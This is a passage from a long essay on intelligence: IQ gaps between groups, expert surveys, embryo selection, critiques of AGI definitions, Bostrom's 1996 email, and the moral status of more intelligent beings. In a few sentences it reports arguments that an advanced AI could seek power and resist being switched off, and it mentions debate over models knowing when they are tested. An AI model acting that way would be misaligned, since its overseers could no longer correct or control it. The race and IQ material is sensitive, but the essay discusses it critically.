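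But this calculation assumes that groups differ only in the ways that individuals within them do, and the rise in scores over the twentieth century shows that this can be badly wrong. In 1952, 0.38 per cent of Dutch test-takers scored above 140. By 1982, 9.12 per cent did by the same norms. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the average rose by about 20 points, which is far too fast for genes to explain. The Dutch of 1952 and 1982 lived in different environments, even if heritability was high in both years. Because part of the rise was specific to particular tests, the gap between generations may differ in kind from the gap between ethnic groups. The rise still shows that the environment can produce average differences of this size.

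The task force found little direct evidence on whether genes contribute to the difference in average IQ between Black and white Americans. In 1961 the psychologist Klaus Eyferth compared children of German women and American soldiers, and found no difference in average IQ between those with Black fathers and those with white fathers. The army had rejected low-scoring recruits, which may have made the two groups of fathers more alike. Other researchers used blood groups to estimate how much African ancestry Black Americans had, and found no significant correlation with IQ.

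The environmental explanations were also incomplete. Matching families by income and education reduced the difference in scores but did not remove it. The anthropologist John Ogbu noted that low-status minorities in several countries, including Japan's Burakumin, who look no different from other Japanese, do worse at school. He thought children try less hard if they expect no reward for it, but nobody had established how much of the American gap this explained. Many geneticists now regard the genetic explanation as discredited, but a small group of researchers still defends it.

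### What surveys of experts can show

Three surveys have asked experts about these questions, with very different response rates.

| Survey | People invited | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Snyderman and Rothman, 1984 | 1,020 | 661 (65%) |
| Rindermann and colleagues, 2013–14 | 1,345 | 265 (20%), of whom 71 answered on national differences |
| Clark and colleagues, 2021 | 4,603 | 470 (10%) |

*Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (Snyderman and Rothman, 1987) drew its sample from organisations of psychologists, educational researchers, sociologists and geneticists. Asked about the IQ gap between Black and white Americans, 45 per cent attributed it to both genes and environment, 15 per cent to environment alone and 1 per cent to genes alone. Another 24 per cent thought the data insufficient, and 14 per cent did not answer. Those who chose both genes and environment could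 include people who thought genes contributed almost nothing and people who thought they contributed nearly everything. On average, respondents also rated intelligence tests as somewhat biased against Black Americans.

To check whether nonrespondents held different views, Snyderman and Rothman telephoned 40 of them. Their answers were similar to the respondents' on the questions that enough of them answered to compare, and most said they had been too busy to reply. The survey's main weakness is its respondents' expertise, since a quarter felt unqualified to judge the evidence on heritability. The results are also more than 40 years old.

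Selection is a much bigger problem in the later surveys. Suppose 30 per cent of a profession hold some view, and 15 per cent of them reply to a survey, compared with 8 per cent of the rest of the profession. The overall response rate is then about 10 per cent, and about 45 per cent of respondents hold the view.

For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence*, Rindermann, Becker and Coyle (2016) recruited respondents mainly through specialist journals and a society of intelligence researchers. The 71 people who answered on differences between countries gave genes an average weight of 17 per cent, the highest for any single cause. The questionnaire listed quality and quantity of education separately, and together they came to 22 per cent. The standard deviation for genes was 24 points, larger than the average, so a few very high ratings probably pulled the average up. Rindermann and colleagues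 accept that self-selection could have biased the results, though they saw no sign that people's politics had affected who took part.

In *Expert Survey*, presented at a 2013 conference, Rindermann, Coyle and Becker had reported answers to another question. According to Thompson (2016), a blog on intelligence research, it asked about the sources of the IQ gap between Black and white Americans. Respondents disagreed widely. On average they attributed 47 per cent of the gap to genes, but 17 per cent of those with an opinion attributed none of it to genes and 5 per cent attributed all of it. The respondents may also have been unusual. They rated the blog of Steve Sailer, a writer known for genetic explanations of racial differences, highest for accurate media coverage, although only 26 of them rated it.

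Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, surveyed a broader group, psychology professors at leading American universities. One of the ten controversial claims they asked about was that genes explain at least a tenth of racial differences in intelligence test scores. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), the average answer was 29, but answers ranged from 0 to 100. The specialists' views may differ because they know more, or because people drawn to genetic explanations are more likely to enter the field and answer its surveys. These data aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

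### Self-censorship, sanctions and closed data

In the same survey, professors who thought a controversial claim was true were generally more reluctant to discuss it. Open debate may therefore make the consensus against such claims look stronger than it is. Professors rated their risk of being attacked on social media for sharing their views at 64 out of 100, but their own support for shaming a colleague this way averaged only 11. Either they overestimate their colleagues' hostility, or a hostile minority is enough to frighten them. Tenured professors censored themselves as much as others did, presumably because tenure does not protect them from insults.

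*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 paper, reports that universities and other bodies had sanctioned hundreds of scholars for controversial ideas, and that the rate had risen over ten years. In one American survey, 4 to 11 per cent of faculty said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. These figures cover all subjects, so they do not show how often intelligence researchers are punished.

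Researchers also face limits on data and publication. In 2022 the behavioural geneticist James Lee wrote that the US National Institutes of Health had denied scientists access to some of its genetic data for studies of intelligence and education because it considered such work stigmatising. In the same year *Nature Human Behaviour* issued guidance that allows editors to reject papers because of possible harm to social groups. Critics have also called the journal *Intelligence* racist because of its papers about group differences and some members of its editorial board, a charge that its editor, Haier (2020), denied.

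### Restraint or open inquiry

People who argue for restraint in intelligence research point to past harm. *The Problem with Intelligence* describes how people used the idea of intelligence to justify male dominance, colonial rule and racial hierarchy. Defenders of open inquiry reply that scientific criticism corrects such errors. It doesn't always do so, and the correction can come too late. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham claimed that US Army tests showed the superiority of northern Europeans, and in 1930 he publicly withdrew the claim. By then Congress had restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe, and it kept the restrictions until 1965. Historians disagree about how much the tests influenced the law.

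A second concern is that extremists will misuse the research. The man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 cited genetic research in his manifesto, including a large study of educational attainment. That study covered people of European ancestry and did not compare races, so a ban on research into group differences would not have kept it from him. Preventing all misuse would require giving up much of behavioural genetics.

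Researchers can also present weak evidence as if it were settled. Rindermann and colleagues cite an estimated average IQ of 60 for Malawi. Taken literally, this would put the average Malawian below more than 99 per cent of people in the norm group, and within the range that doctors in rich countries associate with intellectual disability. The scores far more likely reflect, in part, schooling and unfamiliar tests. When the psychologist Robert Serpell asked children to copy patterns, Zambian children did better than English children with wire, which they often played with, worse with pencil and paper, and equally well with clay.

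The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the usual case for free inquiry fails when a society is already inclined to believe that a disadvantaged group is inferior, because people will give weak evidence too much weight and the group will suffer for it. This is a strong reason to demand better evidence before publicising such claims, but a weaker reason to prevent the research. People who are already prejudiced will make these claims without waiting for studies, and if researchers stay silent, the claims will go unanswered.

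James Flynn's career supports that reply. Flynn was a socialist who set out to refute Jensen, and his work brought to light the rise in average scores now called the Flynn effect. This rise became one of the best arguments that environments can cause large gaps between groups. If universities had silenced Jensen in 1969, Flynn might never have done this work.

Intelligence tests have also protected people. Comparisons of children's scores helped to show that low levels of lead cause harm, which strengthened the case for removing it from petrol. Since 2002 the US Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and courts use IQ scores to help identify them. Mensa Foundation's *Breaking the Taboo*, by the psychologist Russell Warne, gives "health literacy" as an example of the harm done by avoiding the subject of intelligence. Warne thinks this ability to follow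 a doctor's instructions may be largely general intelligence, and that epidemiologists miss useful findings because they don't make the connection. He is chief scientist at a company that sells IQ tests, but his suggestion can be tested. His suggestion and the research on lead both concern individuals, so someone could support all this work and still want restraint in comparing ethnic groups.

### Embryo selection

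Companies now sell a new form of the choice Galton had in mind. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to rank embryos from fertility treatment by predicted IQ. In 2025 another, Nucleus Genomics, began charging about $6,000 for embryo comparisons that included intelligence. The predictions come from polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants.

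Siblings differ by about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people do. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos should therefore gain about

15 × √(R²/2) × 1.54

points over choosing at random, where 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten lies above the average. With an R² of 5 per cent, the gain is 3.7 points. It would be smaller in practice, because part of a score's predictive power comes from family circumstances that siblings share. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. Heliospect claimed more than six, which by this formula requires a score that explains over 13 per cent of the variance between siblings' genetic prospects as well as between strangers.

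Supporters stress that parents make this choice freely, whereas Virginia forced sterilisation on Carrie Buck. Critics worry about pressure on parents, unequal access and a revival of the belief that some people's genes make them worth more. The scores predict less accurately for people without European ancestry, because most of the studies behind them recruited Europeans. For the same reason, comparing the average scores of two ancestry groups can't show whether the groups differ genetically in intelligence.

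## Documented cases: how that sensitivity enters discussion of AI

In March 2023 a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about early tests of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The team gave the model new and difficult problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and concluded that it showed the first "sparks" of general intelligence. The paper took its definition of intelligence from a statement that Linda Gottfredson wrote in 1994 and 52 researchers signed.

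The definition lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. It does not mention race, although other parts of the statement do.

### The "Sparks" citation

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna followed up the citation on their podcast about AI hype and read out the sentence that introduced the definition (Hanna and Bender, 2023, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*). Bender said she had hoped to find psychologists correcting *The Bell Curve* but found them defending it, and she described the passage on group averages as racism. Hanna suspected that computer scientists borrow the idea of intelligence from psychology more because it looks measurable than out of conviction.

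Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, credit Bubeck's team with quickly removing the citation and the definition after learning of the statement's background. In the version dated 13 April 2023, the team says there is no generally agreed definition of intelligence and uses an informal one based on reasoning, planning and learning from experience, all of which were also in the 1994 definition. The team therefore dropped its source but kept most of its idea of intelligence and its conclusion about GPT-4.

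Bender and Hanna now object that the paper's definition has no references to psychology or neuroscience. This is compatible with their earlier complaint, because the team could have cited other psychologists. But Bender and Hanna wrongly say that the team had no other source to cite, since Legg and Hutter had already collected some 70 definitions. Bender and Hanna also describe *The Bell Curve* as attributing racial differences in intelligence mostly to genes, although Herrnstein and Murray did not estimate the shares due to genes and environment.

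Hanna and Bender's stronger objection, which has nothing to do with eugenics, was that nobody had shown that human tests such as the bar exam measure anything useful in a language model. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, quoted in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), said the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims." Both criticisms would apply equally if the team had not cited the 1994 statement.

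A 2024 blog post, *The General Intelligence of Robots*, combines the two kinds of criticism, calling the statement appalling and asking which year's human scores an AI should be compared with, since average scores have risen so much. The second criticism is a real problem for anyone who wants to give a machine an IQ, but Bubeck's team did not calculate one.

### A new source and the same objection

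Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* from mainstream psychology. Hanna and Bender (2025) looked up the psychologists behind this list. They found that critics had accused Raymond Cattell of promoting eugenics as part of a new religion, and that he had thanked white supremacists in the preface to a book. John Carroll, whose hierarchy of abilities the list follows, had signed the 1994 statement.

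But Hanna and Bender added that the definition would be part of a eugenic project even if its sources had no such connections, because it turns intelligence into numbers and ranks people by them. They also disliked using a "well-educated adult" as the standard, because it implies that some people have more of the right kind of mind than others.

The standard does imply that some adults would fall short of it. But a method's history does not show whether it works. Carroll's hierarchy rests on data from many researchers, so it does not depend on Cattell's politics. Francis Galton introduced the idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed the formula that researchers, including critics of IQ, still use. Bender and Hanna's claim that general intelligence cannot be measured is a factual claim that evidence from tests could settle.

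### Five ways the history might matter

The philosopher Stephen Cave makes a more cautious case in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He takes no position on the science of general intelligence, but suggests five ways its political history may affect the debate about AI. He presents these as lines of enquiry rather than findings.

One argument is that people overrate intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that people in the eighteenth century gave more credit to hard work and thrift, and that even Galton thought great achievement required zeal as well as ability. Intelligence tests also leave out much that societies depend on, including leadership, altruism and wisdom.

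Cave also thinks praising intelligence may keep some people out of the technology industry. In 2015 Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found that women and Black Americans were less common in academic fields whose members believed success required brilliance. A 2010 study found that managers favoured men over equally good women more strongly when their organisation stressed merit. These studies are the best evidence for any of Cave's suggestions, though neither examined AI companies.

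Demis Hassabis has spoken of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, including climate change. Cave links this hope to an old belief that superior minds should master nature, and worries that it makes people less willing to reduce their consumption.

He makes a similar point about jobs. Because people associate intelligence with the professions, they may worry too much about AI replacing lawyers and too little about its effects on the poor. The worry about professionals has looked more reasonable since 2023, when researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated that language models could affect higher-paid jobs more than lower-paid ones.

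Finally, Cave suggests that equating intelligence with dominance makes people fear superintelligence. Aristotle held that people with superior reason are natural masters and those without it natural slaves, and European empires used similar arguments to justify conquest. People who grew up with this idea might expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. Cave quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that affluent white men are the loudest voices on the subject, and adds that they have the most to lose, because a claim to superior intelligence has long been used to justify their position.

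This may help explain why stories about robot uprisings are so popular, but it doesn't address the main argument for taking the danger seriously. Aristotle was saying who ought to rule, while people who warn about superintelligence are predicting what a machine might do. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, which Hanna and Bender ridicule in the same podcast episode, says that gaining power is useful for achieving almost any goal. A machine could seek power for that reason, and people could fear that it would, without either believing that the machine deserved to rule.

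The evidence about who fears AI is also mixed. American surveys have repeatedly found that women are more worried about AI than men are, although much of that worry concerns jobs and privacy rather than machines taking over. White men may be prominent in the debate simply because they hold many senior positions in AI.

### Values in the definition of AGI

Cave calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as the word "brave" does. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, show how values enter definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gives no weight to unpaid work. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine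 could make coffee in an unfamiliar home. By contrast, a framework from Google DeepMind leaves out physical tasks. A machine could pass the investment test and fail the coffee test, and no experiment can show which one people should care about.

They want researchers to make such choices openly, but do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and recommend replacing AGI with several more specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. They say the term's popularity gives a false impression of agreement. They also criticise researchers who present value judgements as purely technical, citing Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence as an example. The formula does involve a choice, since it gives most weight to simple environments,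 but it is hard to see how that choice is political.

Their own comparison with health shows that a concept can involve values and still be useful for measurement. People may disagree about whether health includes happiness, but doctors can still measure blood pressure, and a marathon runner is clearly healthier than a patient in intensive care. Similarly, values help determine which abilities a definition of AGI includes, but whether a machine has one of those abilities is a factual question.

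### Eugenics and the goal of AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of AGI grew out of eugenics. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements hope to transform humanity through technology, use reason and evidence to do good, or protect the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' shared members and ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They say that the movements rank people by intelligence and hope to create machines or enhanced humans that surpass the highest-ranked. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the argument sympathetically.

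Some of the historical links are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, Nick Bostrom discussed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought this would happen too slowly to matter. His book *Superintelligence* also considers selecting embryos to raise human intelligence.

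The transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to earlier uses of the acronym in 2023. They said it treats very different movements as something like a conspiracy and ignores left-wing transhumanists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues share many of the critics' concerns, but they too warn that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk making their opponents sound more alike than they are.

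Bender and Hanna describe Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen as billionaires who promote a modern form of eugenics, citing the two men's calls for people in rich countries to have more children. They also say that both men believe badly developed AGI could end humanity. Musk has often said so, but Andreessen dismissed the idea in a 2023 essay. People in these movements disagree about whether to build AGI quickly, slowly or not at all, so a shared history can't explain their positions very well.

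Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres also object, on engineering grounds, to building a system whose uses nobody has defined. Engineers can test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but they can't test a machine for every task that people might give it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who promises safe AGI. The worry doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and some of the people whom Gebru and Torres criticise share it.

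### Bostrom's 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he sent in 1996 to a mailing list for Extropians, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. The email was about offensive ways of speaking. As an example, Bostrom stated bluntly that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that he meant a difference in average IQ and did not think it justified treating anyone badly. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the statement.

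In the apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and completely repudiated it. He said it did not represent his views in 1996 or in 2023, and that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair. He said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, and left that question to others. Many readers thought he should have rejected the genetic explanation, while some defenders thought it was honest not to claim knowledge he lacked. The Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement he had influenced, condemned the email.

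Oxford University, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, investigated. According to Bostrom's website, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere. The institute closed in April 2024, but the email was probably not the main reason. The institute's final report says the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, more than two years before the apology.

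The email is relevant to Bostrom's reputation and to whether Black researchers would have felt welcome at his institute. It may also give readers reason to examine his judgement more carefully when he writes about human populations, as in his discussion of embryo selection. It is much less relevant to his arguments about machines. *Superintelligence* argues that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that many goals would give it reasons to gain resources and resist being switched off. Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on the average IQ of any human group, and readers can assess them without trusting Bostrom.

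### Do beliefs about IQ influence beliefs about AI?

Some people suspect that others dismiss superintelligence because the idea of IQ makes them uncomfortable. Hanania suggests that views on IQ affect views on AI in the opposite way, because debates about g have encouraged belief in a single scale of intelligence. He calls the objections to g "ridiculous", so he may mean that answering bad arguments has made people too confident in the idea of intelligence.

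Bender and Hanna offer the clearest evidence for the suspicion about discomfort. They explicitly say that the idea of superintelligence rests on the same view of intelligence as IQ testing, and they reject both. But they also have other reasons for doubting claims about AI. Bender thinks that language models only manipulate the form of language and that people imagine a mind behind the text, and this view doesn't depend on her opinion of IQ tests.

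Discomfort with IQ seems to matter much less among people who work in AI. One reader of Yudkowsky's chess story doubted that anyone in Silicon Valley is still an "IQ denier". The daily disagreements this reader saw were about other matters, such as how fast AI could speed up its own development and whether models know when someone is testing them. This is one person's impression of a small and unusual group, so it is little evidence about academics or the public.

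People can also take superintelligence seriously without caring much about IQ. Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, but when asked for his IQ, he said he had no idea and that people who boast about theirs are losers.

The timing is a problem for Hanania's suggestion. In 1965, I. J. Good described machines far more intelligent than any person, four years before Arthur Jensen's article revived the public argument about IQ. The idea of a single scale is much older than intelligence tests. Medieval scholars ranked all of creation in a "great chain of being", with stones at the bottom, followed by plants, animals, humans and angels. Predictions about AI may also encourage the idea independently of g because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a single order along which it grows. Debates about g may have strengthened the idea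 in some people, but they can't be its only source.

Pinker accepts g but rejects superintelligence, so the two beliefs don't always go together, though one exception can't rule out a tendency. If 60 per cent of people who accept g expected superintelligence, compared with 40 per cent of people who reject g, the link would be substantial, yet four in ten of those who accept g would still not expect superintelligence.

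Suppose a survey found that people who accept g are more likely to expect superintelligence than people who reject g. This result would not show whether discomfort with IQ makes people dismiss superintelligence or defending g makes people believe in a single scale, because either could produce it. Political views or an interest in technology could also produce it by influencing both beliefs.

Researchers would get a better answer from an experiment that randomly assigned people to read a history of IQ testing and eugenics, a defence of g, or an article on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then say how likely they thought superintelligence was, and whether mice, chimpanzees, people and machines belong on one scale of intelligence. If discomfort affects these judgments, people who read the history should find superintelligence less likely than those who read the unrelated article. If Hanania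 is right, those who read the defence should find it more likely and be more willing to use a single scale.

The researchers could also give everyone the same argument for superintelligence, but replace "intelligence" with "problem-solving ability" for half of each group. If the history of eugenics made people reject only the version with "intelligence", they would probably be reacting to the word rather than to the argument. With about 400 people in each group being compared, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It might still miss the effect of hearing these arguments for many years, which reading one article can't reproduce.

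## Moral argument: do differences in intelligence change what is owed?

In a February 1809 letter, excerpted in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, the American president Thomas Jefferson discussed his earlier doubts about whether Black people were as intelligent as white people, but wrote that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights." He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property.

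Jefferson did not live by this principle. He enslaved more than 600 people during his life, and in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow, 8 Oct. 1809* he privately attributed Grégoire's evidence of Black writers' talent to credulity. But no test result could refute the principle, which gives it an advantage over the claim that all groups are equally intelligent.

The Newton remark concerns power over other people, which is only one thing that intelligence might affect. Philosophers also ask whose interests count and how much each being has at stake. The answers to these questions can differ, as with a newborn, whose interests count although nobody would let a baby govern. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should do but have no right to force the patient to do it.

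### Whose interests count

The philosopher Peter Singer quotes Jefferson's remark in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and extends it to other species. Under his principle of equal consideration, similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A being has interests if it can suffer or enjoy things, so a mouse has them and a stone does not. The being's pain counts regardless of how well it reasons.

Equal consideration can require unequal treatment. Singer imagines an earthquake that leaves one person in agony with a crushed leg and another in slight pain with a cut thigh. A rescuer who has two doses of morphine should give both to the person in agony, because even the second dose will relieve more pain than it would for the other person. Similarly, a pig has an interest in not suffering but none in voting, so equal consideration does not require giving it a vote.

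Many people think that humans matter more than animals because humans can reason, plan and reflect on themselves. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) tests this belief against the case of humans who are conscious but whose mental capacities are from birth no higher than those of the most developed animals. This group excludes most people with intellectual disabilities, who can talk, work and make decisions.

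Most people believe surgeons may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life. Nobody suggests killing a human being with similar or lower capacities for the same purpose, even to save several people. Someone who holds both views must either change one of them or find a relevant difference between the human and the chimpanzee. McMahan thinks nobody has found one. The philosophers who first made this comparison wanted better treatment for animals and assumed that the humans deserved full protection. But McMahan accepts that raising the question could lead to worse treatment of disabled people, and the eugenics laws are a good reason to take that risk seriously.

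The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to ranking people like Sesha alongside animals. She argues that philosophers who do this usually know very little about such people. Sesha does not speak, but she loves music and forms deep attachments. Kittay also rejects the idea that a person's moral standing depends on a list of mental abilities. She argues that everyone has a claim to care because everyone is some mother's child.

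Kittay is probably right that outsiders underestimate such people, much as poorly designed tests have led researchers to underestimate animals. But the problem remains if even one human being really has only the capacities McMahan describes. Kittay's argument about relationships does not depend on capacities, so it covers such a person too. However, McMahan points out that a late-term fetus is also human and the child of human parents. Anyone who thinks these facts give full moral protection will find it hard to defend late abortion by arguing that the fetus lacks full moral status. Some people will accept that consequence, but many who defend disabled people's rights would not.

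### Equality above a threshold

Ordinary adults also differ in how well they reason, yet most people believe that all adults have equal moral standing. The philosopher John Rawls explained this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the idea of a range property. Being inside a circle is an example, because points near the centre are no more inside it than points near the edge. In Rawls's theory, people are entitled to equal justice if they have at least a minimum sense of justice and a minimum capacity to form a view of what makes a life good, and having more of either makes no difference to this entitlement.

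Arneson (1999), in *What, if anything, renders all humans morally equal?*, takes up Singer's challenge to the belief that all humans have the same basic worth. If reasoning is so important that having some of it gives a being high status, it is hard to see why having more does not give higher status. Arneson calls this a "pressure of reason". Suppose someone could score the relevant capacities from 0 to 100, and the threshold for high status was 50. A being that scored 49 would have lower status than one that scored 51, while people who scored 51 and 99 would have the same status, even though their scores are much further apart.

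The political philosopher Ian Carter replies that respecting people requires refusing to assess their inner capacities, which he calls opacity respect. An official at a polling station may check that a voter is an adult, but would insult her by measuring how well she reasons. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) accepts that people's capacities vary, but argues that society does and should make a person's status depend only on whether their capacities fall within a certain range, not on their exact position in it.

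Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, makes two objections. First, the duty not to look inside people could itself be stronger for some people than for others, since those with more agency might lose more if others ignored it. Second, looking inside people need not destroy respect for them. English courts, for example, traditionally reduced murder to manslaughter when provocation had made the killer lose self-control, but they still held the killer responsible. Carter still gives a good practical reason for treating citizens as equals, which is that a government that graded its citizens' worth would make mistakes and could easily abuse the power. This reason applies less strongly to a superior being that could grade them accurately.

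Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, looks for a property that explains why the threshold is where it is. Kirby discusses two of Waldron's examples. Thomas Hobbes held that people are equal because each is a threat the others cannot safely ignore, while John Locke held that they are equal because each can come to know God through abstract thought. Waldron's own defence of equality is ultimately religious.

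Kirby replies that such properties raise the same problem, because people differ in them too. Some people are more dangerous than others, and some think more deeply about God. The Hobbesian answer would also give humans no protection from a machine they could not threaten. A religious answer does not have that weakness, but it will not persuade people who reject the religion.

None of these replies fully answers Arneson, but Kirby notes that the pressure of reason is only a presumption, which other considerations could outweigh. Singer's principle also avoids much of the difficulty because it compares particular interests, such as two people's interest in avoiding the same pain, without first ranking the individuals who have them. If one being feels more than another, that affects how much it can gain or lose, but an equal amount of pain still counts equally for both.

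### How much each being has at stake

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan imagines four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Regan believes that the dog has the same inherent value as each person, but he would still put the dog overboard, because it would lose less by dying than any of the people would. A person might lose friendships, plans and decades of learning. On this view, intelligence matters indirectly, because it makes some of these goods possible.

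McMahan adds that the strength of a being's interest in staying alive depends on its psychological connection to its own future. An adult has memories and intentions that link one year to the next, while a fetus has almost none. He therefore discounts the value of the future life when the connection is weak. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the discount.

| | Value of the future life | Strength of the connection | Interest in staying alive |
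|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Late-term fetus | 80 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Suppose that doctors could give normal intelligence to an adult whose capacities had always been like a chimpanzee's. The discount implies that the patient would have only a weak interest in the treatment, because the change would be so great that little would connect the person before it with the person after it. McMahan finds this counterintuitive. He suggests that the main reason to provide the treatment is impersonal: it is better that someone lives the richer life, whoever that is. But that reason also seems to favor raising the intelligence of animals, a problem he leaves unsolved. Under the discount, an ordinary person might likewise gain little from becoming a superintelligence with which they had almost nothing in common.

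The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that the weight of an interest should depend on the status of the being that has it, and that status depends on psychological capacities (as summarized in Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020). If a person's status were 1 and a mouse's were 0.05, a mouse would have to suffer 20 times as much as a person for its pain to count equally. Singer would count the same amount of pain equally in both.

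Kagan's view fits the common belief that people matter more than mice even when their pain is equal. But it is hard to see why a toothache should matter less because the sufferer cannot do algebra. The view also risks counting intelligence twice. If a person's intelligence already makes death a greater loss, multiplying that loss by a higher status gives intelligence a second effect, which needs its own justification.

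Even the more modest claim, that richer minds have more to lose, has exceptions. A person at the dentist knows the pain will soon end, while a dog at the vet does not, so the dog's fear may be worse. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", because people who know both kinds of life prefer the thinker's. But nobody has lived as both Socrates and a fool, or as both a human and a pig, and the people Mill had in mind as judges valued thinking.

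The claim also provides little support for ranking people by IQ. A test score does not show how much someone enjoys music or loves their children, and a person with a low score may have more to live for than one with a high score. The differences between people and mice are much larger, and they concern whether a being can make long-term plans at all. Even there, estimates of how much each stands to lose are rough, because nobody can measure well-being across species on a common scale.

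### The consistency argument

If intelligence justifies placing humans above animals, the same principle could place other beings above humans. The argument has three steps:

1. Humans have higher moral status than animals because humans are much more intelligent.
2. Another being could exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed animals.
3. That being would therefore have higher moral status than humans.

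McMahan calls such beings "supra-persons". He imagines that genetic enhancement has given them minds that exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, as well as longer lives and the capacity for much greater well-being.

Suppose everyone agrees that killing one innocent person is permissible only if there is no other way to save about 1,000 others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons could justify killing one ordinary person. Justifying the killing of one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. He stresses that these speculations prove nothing.

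The differences in his example are small compared with the difference between how people treat humans and how they treat animals. Most people would kill a chimpanzee to save a human life. If supra-persons had the same status relative to humans that humans now have relative to chimpanzees, they could kill a human to save one of their own. Supra-persons could have a higher status than humans without the gap being that large, but anyone who defends the present treatment of chimpanzees needs to explain why a superior being should treat humans better.

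One way to resist the conclusion is to defend a threshold. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a being either can or cannot take part in giving and responding to reasons. If it can, others must reason with it rather than manipulate it, and may hold it responsible for what it does. Being much better at reasoning would not change these duties in any comparable way, so an enhanced person would be more capable without being a higher kind of being. People already differ greatly in intelligence, and Buchanan sees no reason to abandon equality because of it.

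McMahan accepts that having more of the same capacities might not be enough to change what a being is owed. But enough improvement in those capacities could produce new ones, as it seems to have done in human evolution. For example, a supra-person might be able to experience someone else's feelings directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view, which could make it much better at recognising what others need. McMahan says a single threshold, with all humans above it and all animals below, looks "too congenial to be true".

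Accountability may also come in degrees. A dog can learn not to bite visitors, and a small child is partly responsible for hitting a friend. If people still place themselves in a different category from dogs, beings who almost never made moral mistakes might place humans in a lower category for similar reasons. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases higher moral status on personhood must also accept a still higher status for radically enhanced persons.

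Buchanan has a good reply, because he explains why it matters whether others can reason with a being, and anyone who proposes a second threshold has to identify an equally important change there. McMahan's examples show that such a change is conceivable, but being faster or better at mathematics would not be enough. Buchanan's account has the most difficulty with human beings who fall below his threshold because they cannot give or respond to reasons, since most people still consider them equals.

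Another way to resist is to choose a criterion other than intelligence. If the capacity to feel determines whose interests count, as Singer believes, a superintelligent machine would not outrank a person. A machine that felt nothing would have no interests, however intelligent it was. People who accept this criterion must also give animals' suffering much more weight than most people now do, but this is a drawback only for those who want to keep treating animals as they do.

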